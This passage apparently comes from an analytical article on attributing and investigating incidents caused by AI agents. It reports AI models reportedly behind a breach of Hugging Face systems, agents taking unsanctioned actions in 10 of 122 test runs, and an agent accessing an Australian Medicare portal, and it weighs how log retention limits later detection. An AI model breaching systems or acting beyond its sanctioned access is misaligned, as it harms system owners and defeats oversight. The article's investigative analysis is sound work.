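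For liability, identifying the company matters more than identifying the agents. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as believing that OpenAI had "no malicious intent". The article adds that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint, and that the case was likely to raise questions about liability.

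### Two smaller cases

Attribution is much easier when there are few runs and the investigator controls all of them. In one test, the UK government's AI Security Institute assigned 19 unsanctioned actions to 10 of 122 runs. A person can read the records of 19 actions, so this investigation wouldn't have to rely on a classifier. Those 10 runs were 8% of the total, and the 95% interval for the rate in similar future runs would be about 4% to 14% (calculated).

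The other case shows how long an outside party may wait to learn of an incident. An AI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. The Australian government received a report on 10 September, 84 days later. A log with 30-day retention would have deleted the record of the access in mid-July, and one with 90-day retention would have deleted it six days after the report.
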